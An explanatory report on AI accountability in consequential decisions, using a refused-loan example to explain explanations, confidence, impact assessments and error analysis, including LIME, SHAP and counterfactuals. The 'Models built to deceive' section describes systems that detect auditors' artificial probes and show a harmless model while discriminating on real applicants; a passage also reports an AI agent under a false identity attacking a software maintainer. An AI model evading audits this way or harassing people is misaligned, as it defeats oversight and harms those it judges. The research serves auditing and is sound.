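# Explainability, confidence measures, impact assessments and error analysis as tools of AI accountability

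## What accountability requires of an automated decision

Banks, employers, hospitals and public agencies use AI systems to make or prepare decisions about who gets credit, work, care or benefits. A consequential decision is one that materially affects a person's access to such things. The operator is the organisation that uses the system to decide, and the developer is the one that builds and supplies it, although a large bank may well be both. AI accountability is the body of law, engineering and administrative practice that aims to make operators and developers answer for consequential decisions. Much of its evidence comes from four tools: explanations of a decision, measures of how certain the system was, assessments of likely harm, and analysis of the system's errors. The value of that evidence depends on who receives it and what they can do with it, which is where the usual definition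 of accountability starts.

### The actor and the forum

Much of the literature on AI takes its definition of accountability from *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a paper about the European Union by Bovens, a scholar of public administration. Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

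Each part of the definition rules something out. A company that chooses what to publish about itself, and when, is under no obligation, and a report addressed to nobody in particular has no forum. The last part, the possibility of consequences, is disputed because reporting, justifying and debating might seem enough on their own. Bovens keeps it because this possibility, even if the consequences never come, separates an account that somebody owes from information that somebody volunteers. The word "consequences" is deliberately broader than "sanctions", since an ombudsman often cannot punish anyone and still gets people redress. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, agrees and adds a step that most descriptions of accountability omit, updating the system after the judgement, on the ground that the purpose is better conduct in future.

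The obligation to explain and justify is often called answerability. Williams, Cloete and colleagues, in *From transparency to accountability of intelligent systems* (2022), compared policy documents and academic definitions and found answerability at the core of nearly all of them, despite their other differences. It is narrower than responsibility. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes three philosophical meanings of responsibility: authorship of an act and liability for it, a duty of care for some task, and the obligation to justify one's conduct with good reasons. Answerability is the third. Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, grounds it in the position of the people affected, who may demand reasons for what others do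 to them with AI. On that view, an operator owes them an explanation even when nobody suspects a mistake.

### A refused loan

A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 loan applications a year. It runs each one through a model, a computer program that uses a rule it derived from past loans to make a prediction from facts about the applicant. Each input, such as income or a missed payment, is called a feature. The output is a score, here the estimated probability that the applicant will default (fail to repay). The lender refuses everyone who scores above a threshold of 0.20. One applicant scores 0.30, so the lender refuses her.

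Her score describes applicants who look like her on paper. If the model is right, about 30 in 100 of them would default and about 70 would repay, and the lender cannot tell from the score which group she belongs to. If she would have repaid, her refusal is a false positive, a case wrongly flagged ("positive" means only that the system raised the flag). An applicant who scores 0.12, gets the loan and defaults is a false negative, a case wrongly missed. The lender learns about its false negatives because they cost it money. It does not learn about its false positives in the same way, since an applicant who is refused a loan never gets the chance to repay it.

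Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. At 0.35 the lender would have accepted this applicant, along with everyone else between 0.20 and 0.35, some of whom would default. The model cannot determine where the threshold should be. The lender chose 0.20 and has to justify that choice, as well as the choice of features. As *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) points out, nobody can measure a future default directly. Lenders instead compute the risk from stand-ins that somebody has to choose, such as credit history and income.

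Several forums might want an account of the refusal. The applicant wants to know why she was refused, and perhaps what she could change. An internal reviewer, employed by the lender and able to reverse the decision, has to judge whether the case deserves another look. A regulator cares more about the pattern across all 10,000 applications than about her case. A court will ask whether the lender broke a particular legal rule; Bovens considers legal accountability the least ambiguous kind because its standards are the most detailed. The public, mostly through journalists and campaign groups, may ask whether lenders should decide this way at all. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. An organisation faces forums that want different information and apply different criteria, so an account that satisfies one may be useless to another.

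The forums also differ in power. The applicant can complain or go to another lender, but she cannot fine anyone, and her best option is often to take her case to a forum that can. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner et al., 2026) studied 43 real disputes over AI systems and found that clear evidence of harm mattered most at the start of a dispute, while the capacity to enforce became decisive once the challengers had won a ruling or a promise. European data protection authorities have fined the facial recognition company Clearview AI several times, but it has largely avoided paying, arguing that a US company without a European presence is outside their jurisdiction.

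### Why automation strains the relation

A forum can ask a human loan officer for reasons, but even the programmers of a machine-learning model may not know exactly how it arrives at its results. Kroll and colleagues observe that somebody still made the design decision to use a system that is hard to interpret when an interpretable one was available. This weakens the inference, drawn by early writers on the subject, that there is a "responsibility gap" because nobody can fairly answer for an output that nobody understands. Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, went further and argued that algorithms are fundamentally understandable.

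Much opacity comes from law and commercial interest. When people in Idaho challenged cuts to their Medicaid budgets, the state claimed that its budgeting formula was a trade secret. Pi and colleagues recount that the challengers then argued instead that the state had denied them any meaningful opportunity to contest the cuts. In 2017 they won a court order to replace the system. Fourteen years into the dispute, the state had still not fully replaced it.

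It can also be unclear who should answer for a decision. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who did what. A credit bureau supplies the data about our applicant, a developer trains the model, the lender's risk department sets the threshold, and a clerk sends the letter. Each can point to another. When a lawsuit accused Workday's software for screening job applicants of discriminating by race, age and disability, the company argued that it only provided software and that its clients made the hiring decisions. The court rejected this argument, although Pi and colleagues note that the case remained unresolved. Air Canada went further and described its own chatbot as "a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions".

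Johnson, in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making* (2022), explains why that move fails. An algorithm cannot have obligations, respond to interrogation or face consequences, so it cannot be the actor, and a program that prints an explanation is obliged to explain only in a metaphorical sense. The actors are the people and organisations that design and use it. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, accept this but argue that in some arrangements no actor is available who can answer, however hard everyone tries, unless the arrangement changes. Their example is OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, which is a system that carries out tasks of many steps with little supervision. One such agent, operating under an invented human identity, attacked the maintainer of a software project after the project rejected its code, and nobody could identify the agent's operator. Nguyen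 and colleagues found 17 of their 20 conditions for unaccountability in this system. They worked from three public documents about a single product, so the count is weak evidence of how common the situation is, but the case does show that the definition can fail at its first term, the actor, although the lender in our example is easy to identify.

Scale causes a different problem, because an automated system repeats the same error in every similar case. Suppose the model reads a settled debt as an unpaid one, and 2% of applicants have such a debt. The lender then misreads the records of 200 people a year. Anyone it refuses as a result gets a separate letter and has no reason to suspect that there are others. Williams and colleagues write that automated systems "scale" whatever flaws a decision process already has. Individual complaints are a poor way to catch these flaws. People who benefit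 from an error seldom report it, and Kroll and colleagues note that some properties of a rule, including discrimination, only show up in a comparison across many people. Averages and selected cases can also mislead. In Arkansas, where an algorithm allocated hours of home care, officials stressed that some recipients had gained hours, although nearly half had suffered substantial cuts. Because the lender's error is uniform, however, a single correction to the model fixes it for all 200 applicants.

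Even with complete information, a forum needs a standard to judge a decision by. Johnson draws a comparison with a bridge collapse. Investigators who trace it to a failed beam can ask whether the manufacturer made the beam to standard, whether the engineers calculated its dimensions properly, whether the contractor installed it correctly and whether anyone let too much weight onto the bridge. Each question relies on a norm that existed before the accident and applied to a particular party. Johnson found few such norms for algorithms, whether for selecting data, weighting features or deciding when a model is accurate enough to use. A lender might turn away seven good borrowers for every three bad ones at a score of 0.30. Without an agreed standard, the forum cannot say whether the lender is doing its job well, however fully the lender explains itself.

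Johnson treats accountability as a social practice that can be partly established. Bovens's definition describes practices in which both sides already accept that the actor owes an explanation. But accountability can seemingly exist even when the actor denies owing one, since otherwise nobody could ever defy accountability. Demands for an account, and even evasive replies to them, can help to establish the obligation over time.

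### The four tools

Against this background the job of each tool is fairly specific. New and Castro grouped them together in a policy report of 2018.

An explanation identifies what produced a particular output, so that the applicant or a reviewer can find out why the lender refused her. The lender supplies it with the decision or afterwards. A confidence measure indicates how far to rely on an output, and it is most useful at the moment of decision, while the lender can still pass the case to a person. The applicant's 0.30 does not show how reliable it is. The data may support it firmly, or they may fit 0.15 almost as well, which would put her below the threshold. An impact assessment is a structured, recorded inquiry into whom the system may harm, how badly, and what the operator will do about it. It starts before the first decision and continues during use. Error analysis takes place after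 decisions are made and compares them with what later happened or with what the correct decision would have been, to establish how often the system goes wrong, for whom and why.

The impact assessment fits the definition least well, because Bovens regards accountability as retrospective and classes consultation beforehand as participation, which is valuable but different. But according to Johnson, decisions made in advance about how a system may be designed and used become the norms by which a forum later judges the actor. If the lender wrote down before launch that it would check how its model treats settled debts, a regulator can ask two years later whether it did.

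### Published code and identical procedures

People often propose two other remedies, but neither can replace these tools. One is to publish the system's source code. Kroll and colleagues argue that disclosure is often neither necessary nor sufficient. Most people can't read code, and even experts struggle to predict from it what a program will do. Machine learning makes this harder, because the code contains the learning method but not the rule the model learned from the data. Publication may also do harm, since applicants who know the formula can adjust the stand-ins without becoming more likely to repay, and the data behind a credit decision are private. Our applicant also can't tell from published code whether the lender used that code on her. Transparency still matters as a source of information for forums, but, as Bovens insists, it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum.

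The other remedy is to prove that everyone went through the same procedure. Kroll and colleagues call this procedural regularity, meaning that the operator made its decisions under "an announced set of rules consistently applied in each case". The operator must fix the rule before it knows whom the rule will affect, anyone with the rule and the inputs must be able to reproduce each decision, and interested parties must not be able to control any random choices. The technique relies partly on a cryptographic commitment, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope. In January the lender seals its model and its threshold of 0.20. It cannot later change either without detection, so when the applicant complains in June, an auditor can check that her refusal followed from the sealed model and threshold. The lender need not publish the model. *FunnelAudit* (2026) cites later systems that prove that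 an agreed audit ran on particular data and models without revealing the data or the models.

This check protects against favouritism and against a clerk who singles someone out, but not against a bad rule, as Kroll and colleagues say. A model that misread every settled debt would pass. They also describe techniques for building limits on discrimination into a system, but Kim (2017), in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, replied that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because bias often comes from broader social processes and not from the code.

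## How explanations of a single decision are computed

With a sealed model, an auditor can confirm that the lender followed its rule when it refused the applicant. The applicant still does not know which facts about her produced her score of 0.30. Suppose two of them count against her, a low income and a missed payment. Someone who has neither but is otherwise identical scores 0.10, the baseline here. The lender can run its model on all four combinations of these two facts, with and without each.

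| Income | Missed payment | Estimated risk | Decision at a threshold of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adequate | No | 0.10 | Accept |
| Low | No | 0.16 | Accept |
| Adequate | Yes | 0.18 | Accept |
| Low | Yes | 0.30 | Refuse |

The faults add 0.06 and 0.08 to the risk separately, but 0.20 together. The 0.06 beyond their sum is an interaction, an effect that only the combination produces, and it causes most of the difficulty in explaining this refusal.

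A lender that wants to explain such scores can choose a model that people can read, or it can keep a model too complex to read (a black box) and compute an explanation afterwards (a post hoc explanation). The best-known post hoc explanations are local surrogates, Shapley values and counterfactuals.

### Models simple enough to read

If the lender's model used only these two features, the table would be the whole model and nobody would need a separate explanation. Real models use more features, so their designers have to limit their form to keep them readable. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) usually counts a model as interpretable if such limits make it useful to someone or consistent with what people know about the domain, for instance that the risk should never fall as missed payments increase.

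One such form is a rule list, which consists of a few if-then statements in a fixed order. The explanation of a decision is the first statement that fits the case. An additive model has a separate curve for each feature, which converts the applicant's value into a contribution, and the model adds up these contributions. In both forms the explanation is the model itself, so it is perfectly faithful, meaning that it describes exactly what produced the output.

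The limits also restrict what a model can express. An additive model that assigned 0.06 to a low income and 0.08 to a missed payment would give the applicant 0.24 instead of 0.30. (Many such models add on a logarithmic scale, which would give 0.27.) The designer can add a term for the pair, but a model with hundreds of such terms is no longer easy to read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) similarly argue in *Why Should I Trust You?* that nobody can follow a prediction when hundreds or thousands of individual features contribute to it, even if they can see every weight.

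### Local surrogates

Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) for models that nobody can read. A complicated function often looks nearly straight from close up, so LIME fits a simple model, the surrogate, to the behaviour of the black box around a single case. It generates many altered copies of the case, runs the black box on each one, and gives more weight to the copies that most resemble the original. It then fits a linear model with only a few features to the weighted results. The coefficients of that linear model are the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for

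$$\xi(x)=\arg\min_{g}\;\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

where *f* is the black box and *g* a candidate surrogate. The term 𝓛 measures how badly *g* matches *f* on the altered copies, with weights π that depend on closeness to the case *x*, and Ω is a penalty for complexity.

LIME requires only the ability to run the model. Hauer, Krafft and Zweig (2023), in *Overview of transparency and inspectability mechanisms to achieve accountability*, note that outsiders with such access can examine a system by feeding it artificial inputs. A regulator could therefore compute its own explanations instead of relying on the lender's.

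LIME is good at exposing gross faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a program that sorted online posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy on posts outside its training data. LIME revealed, as the accuracy figure had not, that the program relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the "Atheism" group.

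For the refused applicant, LIME fits a flat surface to four scores that do not lie on one. If all four combinations get equal weight, the best fit assigns 0.09 to income and 0.11 to the missed payment, and it predicts 0.285 for her instead of 0.30. As the weight shifts towards the combinations closest to hers, the coefficients rise towards 0.12 and 0.14. The model and the applicant are the same throughout, so the difference comes entirely from the weighting, which somebody has to choose. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a strongly curved model may have no faithful linear explanation, even for inputs close to the case, and they suggest reporting how well the surrogate fits. LIME also works from a sample of neighbouring inputs, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) demonstrates that LIME's fitting procedure introduces uncertainty of its own.

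### Shapley values

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrowed a solution from game theory. The Shapley value divides the proceeds of a joint venture among its participants according to what each one adds. In their method, SHAP, the participants are features and the proceeds are the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline. This makes SHAP a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each feature a share of the credit for the output. The share of feature *i* is

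$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the set of all features, *S* is any subset of *F* that excludes feature *i*, and *f*(*S*) is the output when the model has only the features in *S*. The bracketed term is the change in output when *i* is added to *S*. The fraction in front is the proportion of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

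Two features have only two orderings. If low income comes first, it raises the score from 0.10 to 0.16, an increase of 0.06. If it comes after the missed payment, it raises the score from 0.18 to 0.30, an increase of 0.12. The average is 0.09. For the missed payment, the two increases are 0.08 and 0.14, with an average of 0.11. The two shares, 0.09 and 0.11, add up to 0.20, the whole rise above the baseline.

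This rule is appealing because, as Lundberg and Lee showed, it is the only additive attribution with three properties: the shares add up to the output being explained (local accuracy), an absent feature gets no credit (missingness), and a feature's share does not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more (consistency). They also found weights with which LIME's fitting procedure produces Shapley values, though LIME's usual weights, which its designers chose by judgement, do not produce them.

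The shares are harder to compute with more features. Twenty features have more than a million subsets, so SHAP normally estimates the shares from a sample. Leaving out a feature is also difficult. In the table, the fault is simply absent, but most models cannot run without some value for income, so SHAP averages over substitutes. The observational version draws substitute incomes from people who share the applicant's known features, and the interventional version draws them from everybody. The observational average is difficult to estimate, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that SHAP uses the interventional one by default.

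Both methods have problems. Interventional substitution creates unrealistic people, such as a surgeon on the minimum wage, and the shares then depend on how the model scores them. The observational version can credit a feature that the model never uses. If the model uses income and postcode is correlated with income, learning someone's postcode changes their expected score even when the model has no access to it. *Causal SHAP* (2025) tries to correct this by inferring from data which features influence which others, then rescales the shares so that they still add up to the right total. The correction is presumably only as good as the inferred causal structure.

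### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change in the inputs that would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed such explanations with European data protection law in mind. In their example, a loan applicant with an annual income of £30,000 learns that she would have got the loan if her income had been £45,000. She does not need to know how the model works to understand this.

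Finding such a statement is an optimisation problem. The search looks for an altered case *x′* that is as close as possible to the real case *x* but has the desired score *y′*:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

The first term is a penalty for missing the desired score, and the second is the distance from the real case. In practice the program solves the problem repeatedly with larger and larger values of λ, until the score is close enough to the target. For distance, Wachter and colleagues recommend

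$$d(x,x')=\sum_{k}\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

where MAD is the median absolute deviation, the typical distance of feature *k* from its median. A change of £1,000 then counts for little if incomes vary widely. This measure also tends to produce answers that alter only a few features, which makes them easier to communicate.

The choice of distance strongly affects which counterfactuals the search finds. Wachter and colleagues tested the method on a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam score. With a cruder distance, the search produced students with fractional values for race and one with a grade average of −1.6. After corrections, the results were sensible, and those for black students included a change of race, which is evidence that the predictions depended on race. Race may also have affected the predictions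 for the other students, even though their counterfactuals did not change it, because a counterfactual reveals only some of the dependencies in a model.

The method also treats features as if they could change independently, but a higher income may require a new job, which may itself affect the score. Wachter and colleagues accept this simplification, partly because counterfactuals can help people find errors in their data, which does not require a causal model.

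### Two answers to one refusal

The refused applicant has two simple counterfactuals. She would have scored 0.18 with an adequate income or 0.16 without the missed payment, and either change would have been enough to get her the loan. The distance measure determines which one is "closest", and Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals.

A better income would have lowered her score by 0.12, from 0.30 to 0.18. But she could easily conclude from her Shapley shares that it would not have helped, because subtracting the 0.09 for income leaves 0.21. The Shapley rule assigns half of the 0.06 interaction to each fault, although removing either fault would remove the whole interaction.

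A second lender's model might give 0.19 for low income alone and 0.21 for a missed payment alone, with the same 0.10 for neither and 0.30 for both. The shares are again 0.09 and 0.11. At this lender, however, a better income would only lower her score to 0.21, and she would still be refused the loan. Two models can thus give her the same score and the same attribution even though she would have to change different things to get a loan.

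The counterfactuals are also incomplete, because they do not show that her score was three times the baseline or that the missed payment contributed somewhat more to this than her income did. They also depend on the threshold. If the first lender lowered its threshold to 0.17, a better income would no longer be enough, but the shares would stay the same. A reviewer therefore needs the shares to see why her score is so far above the baseline and a counterfactual to see what would have changed the decision.

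*Aumann-SHAP* (2026) combines counterfactuals with Shapley values. It takes the difference in score between a case and its counterfactual and divides it among the features, accounting for interactions separately. For a counterfactual that removes both of the applicant's faults, 0.06 of the change comes from income alone, 0.08 from the missed payment alone and 0.06 from the interaction between them. Splitting the interaction equally gives the ordinary Shapley shares. *Aumann-SHAP* instead breaks the change into small steps and divides the interaction according to how the score moves over those steps.

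### When methods disagree

Practitioners often compute several explanations of the same decision and find that they conflict. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had encountered this. One recalled a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one explanation and towards approval in another.

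Krishna and colleagues then measured the disagreement by comparing LIME, SHAP and four methods based on gradients (the rate at which the output changes as an input changes) on four datasets. One dataset concerned COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts use to predict reoffending, and another covered 1,000 German loan applicants. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for multiple defendants, meaning that features ranked high by one method tended to be ranked low by the other. Disagreement was generally stronger on the loan data, which have 20 features instead of seven. It was also at least as strong for neural networks as for logistic regression, a simple additive model. LIME and SHAP did agree closely on images when both used the same image regions.

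Some of this disagreement is legitimate, because a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change and a Shapley value describes the distance from a baseline. But people have no principled way to choose when explanations conflict. In a second study, 25 participants saw conflicting explanations of COMPAS predictions. They chose SHAP in about 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and the Gradient × Input method in 7%. Their reasons included the theory behind a method, how recent it was, its popularity for tabular data and whether the result matched their intuition. Hardly any of these reasons bear on whether an explanation was faithful to the model. Krishna and colleagues also report that 86% of responses from people who had met such conflicts in their own work revealed either an arbitrary rule of thumb or no way of resolving them, though this figure comes from only 14 people.

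Disagreement between explanation methods is a problem for accountability because an operator can compute several explanations and send out the one it likes best. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods disagree less about their decisions. This would leave the operator fewer differing explanations to choose from, but two methods can agree and both be unfaithful to the model.

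### Models built to deceive

An operator can also deliberately design a system to produce misleading explanations. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) considered an operator that wants to use a discriminatory model but must let a regulator test it. LIME and SHAP both run the model on artificial cases, which often look quite unlike real people, so the researchers trained a detector to recognise these cases. Their system sent real cases to a model that decided purely on race or, for the German loan data, purely on gender. It sent cases that looked artificial to a harmless model that used some irrelevant or innocuous feature, and the explanations then described the harmless model.

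The deception counted as successful for a case if the sensitive feature no longer came first in the explanation.

| Dataset | LIME deceived | SHAP deceived | Real cases on which the system built to deceive SHAP still matched the discriminatory model |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS (6,172 defendants) | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Communities and Crime (1,994 US communities) | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German Credit (1,000 applicants) | 91% | 85% | 80% |

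SHAP was somewhat harder to deceive. Its shares have to add up to the difference from the baseline, which tends to spread the credit over several features. When the harmless model used two features instead of one, the success rate against SHAP fell to 67% on the COMPAS data and 71% on the community data. The systems built to deceive SHAP also failed to discriminate as intended in some real cases, because the detector misjudged those cases. The systems built to deceive LIME matched the discriminatory model on every real case, but they did not work against SHAP, so an operator would need to guess which method the regulator will use.

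*SHLIME* (2025) is a later attempt at an explanation method that withstands the attack. A regulator could also catch these particular models without any explanation method, by comparing their decisions about real people across groups, because those decisions are still discriminatory.

Explanations can mislead unintentionally. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS scores, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin objects that a surrogate model like this one can reproduce a system's outputs while using different features. Age and criminal history are correlated with race in these data, and COMPAS appears to be nonlinear, so the apparent effect of race in the linear model may have come from something else. Rudin prefers to call such surrogates summaries of predictions rather than explanations.

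### What an attribution cannot guarantee

The two lenders with identical shares are an instance of a general result. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues studied attributions that are complete and linear in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). An attribution is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the output and its average over the baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the share it would get on its own. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along a line from the baseline to the case.

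Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reading of an attribution as a statistical test. Suppose the user wants to know whether the score rises or falls as income increases slightly. The test has a specificity, the probability of a correct answer when the first possibility is true, and a sensitivity, the probability of a correct answer when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case over all the models that the user might be facing. The theorem states that

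$$\text{specificity} \le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

for any test that relies only on the attribution. Tossing a coin already achieves 0.5 for each.

The attribution depends on how the model treats the entire baseline, including people very different from the applicant. Her attribution can be given any value by changing how the model treats those people, while leaving it unchanged for applicants similar to her. Two models that respond in opposite ways to small changes in her features can therefore produce the same attribution. So a positive share for a feature does not guarantee that increasing the feature would raise the score, and a share of zero does not guarantee that the feature has no effect.

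The theorem assumes that the feature can vary around the case and that the baseline includes something outside that neighbourhood. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain the bent versions, which is true of neural networks of moderate size but not of linear models. The result concerns only what can be guaranteed, so a user who knows more about the model or its training may still do better than chance.

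Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested ordinary neural networks, ten for each of five tabular and three image datasets. They measured how well attributions revealed which way a feature should change and whether the output responded to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. These results suggest that the theorem matters in practice, although the tabular networks were small.

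Common attribution methods still give the right answer for a linear model, and the gradient is reliable for a sufficiently small change. For other models and larger changes, a specific question can be answered by running the model many times. In one of their examples, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms, whether a 5% change in ten features moves the output by more than 1%, provided that the output cannot change faster than the inputs do. The refused applicant's question needs only two runs, one with a better income and one without the missed payment.

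*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) extends these limits to counterfactuals. It proves that a counterfactual conveys nothing about a model beyond the prediction unless it is stable, which means roughly that the decision also holds for similar cases. If the applicant learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough, she still does not know what the decision would be at that income with slightly lower savings. A guarantee that any higher income would also be enough does not solve this. However, the theorem allows the model to be any continuous function, which is a very large class, and the applicant still learns one true fact about her own case.

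When features are strongly correlated, as income and savings are, retraining a model on similar data can produce one that is equally accurate but relies on savings where the old one relied on income. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can then be faithful to each model, stable from one model to the next, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair. A lender that retrains its model every quarter might therefore give two identical applicants different main reasons for refusal, without any real change in how it assesses risk. The paper includes a template for disclosing this instability.

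### Whether explainability costs accuracy

These problems would matter less if lenders could use readable models. The usual objection is that readable models predict less well. Lundberg and Lee started from this view, writing that complex models that even experts struggle to interpret are often the most accurate on large modern datasets. DARPA, the US defence research agency, illustrated the same view in a funding announcement with a chart in which accuracy falls as explainability rises.

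Rudin calls the necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth and notes that the DARPA chart has no data behind it and no units on its axes. The argument mainly concerns structured data, such as loan applications, stored in tables whose columns have a natural meaning. On such data, Rudin often finds no significant difference in performance between complex and simple models. A list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained far more by interpreting the results and correcting the data. Comparisons on fixed datasets miss this benefit, which could be considerable for a lender whose model handles settled debts incorrectly. However, these examples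 come from Rudin's own career, and Rudin designs interpretable models.

Krishna and colleagues also reported their models' accuracy on the German loan data, where logistic regression, a simple model, was at no obvious disadvantage. It classified 74% of applicants correctly, compared with 75% for a random forest (a large collection of decision trees), 70% for a neural network and 69% for boosted trees (decision trees built in sequence, each correcting the errors of earlier ones). The test set had only 200 people, so one percentage point is two applicants.

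*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, testing 16 interpretable methods on 216 real datasets, but it does not settle the matter either because it compared these methods only with one another and not with black boxes. For predicting quantities, a modern type of additive model (the Explainable Boosting Machine) and automatic searches for formulas did best. For yes-or-no predictions such as loan default, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics did little to help predict which would be, so a lender would have to try several. The study also found an "interpretability tax" in computing time, as methods that search for very compact models take significantly longer to train. Billa and colleagues cite an earlier comparison by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off between interpretability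 and accuracy.

This optimism has limits. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets, but lose accuracy where complicated interactions between variables dominate. Rudin acknowledges that deep learning has a large advantage on images. Language models raise separate problems, because the reasoning text they produce may not faithfully describe how they reached an answer.

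The competition on tabular data has also become stronger since Rudin wrote. Tabular foundation models are neural networks that have already been trained on a great many tables. They take the lender's past loans as input and can predict new cases without further training. *TabTune* (2025) reports that they are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees, at about 85–88% against 83–86%. For a lender with 10,000 loan applications a year, that would mean 200 to 400 more correct predictions. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) reports that one such model, TabPFN-2.5, came out well ahead of carefully tuned tree models on a broad benchmark. The paper also reports that four independent studies found no built-in means of interpretation in an earlier version, TabPFN v2, which depends entirely on post hoc tools.

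So a modest trade-off does seem to exist on average, although the comparison is with boosted trees, not with the best readable models. A lender also cannot infer from a benchmark average how large the gap is on its own data. To justify a black box, the lender would have to train a good readable model and measure the difference.

*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) modifies tabular foundation models so that each prediction is a weighted average of the outcomes of past cases, and reports performance on a par with existing models of this kind across 55 datasets. A reviewer could then see which earlier borrowers produced the applicant's 0.30 and how much each counted. It would still be hard to tell why the network treats those borrowers as similar to her.

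## What explanations do for the person affected and for the reviewer

The refused applicant might use an explanation to correct a factual error, improve her chances next time, or contest the decision. A reviewer or regulator might use one to look for a fault in the lender's system. These uses need different information, and the legal duties to explain serve some much better than others.

### Correcting, changing, contesting and auditing

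To correct a factual error, the applicant needs to know the values that the model used and the source of each one, but almost nothing about the model itself. If the letter mentions an unpaid debt of $900, she can recognise it as the one she settled last year. The words "credit history" would not help her do this, however much credit history affected the score. She needs the source because the error may be in somebody else's records. *Fed's AI Warning Puts Banks' Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (PYMNTS, 2026) notes that a US lender must identify the company that supplied a consumer report if the report contributed to a refusal. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) explains that Colorado will require banks from January 2027 to show customers all the data that AI used to refuse them.

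To change her position, she needs a counterfactual about something she can change. She cannot undo a missed payment, so only the counterfactual about income is useful as advice. It also has to stay true long enough for her to act on it. If the lender retrains its model or lowers its threshold while she is looking for better-paid work, she may meet the old condition and be refused again. The lender could prevent this by promising to honour the condition for, say, six months.

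She can also contest the decision while accepting every fact in it. Perhaps she missed the payment because she was in hospital, or she thinks a lender should not turn away seven good borrowers to avoid three bad ones. To do so, she needs the lender's criteria, its justification for them, and access to someone who can reverse the decision. Shapley shares and counterfactuals describe how the model behaves, but the lender still has to justify why it should behave that way.

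An auditor needs far more material: many cases, their outcomes, the applicants' group memberships and preferably the ability to run the model. One explanation can provide a lead, as when LIME showed that a program relied on the word "Posting". But one letter cannot reveal a pattern such as the 200 misread debts, and the detail an auditor needs to find it would overwhelm the applicant.

### What a US lender has to say

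The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires US lenders to give applicants they turn down specific reasons, usually in a letter called an adverse action notice. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the rules, known as Regulation B, and an official commentary on them. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must accurately describe the factors that the lender actually considered or scored. The lender may not omit a principal reason even if the applicant might not see how it relates to creditworthiness, as with the age of her car. America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* points out that the lender also may not say merely that she failed its internal standards or did not reach a qualifying score.

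Otherwise the duty is fairly light. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The lender does not have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence".

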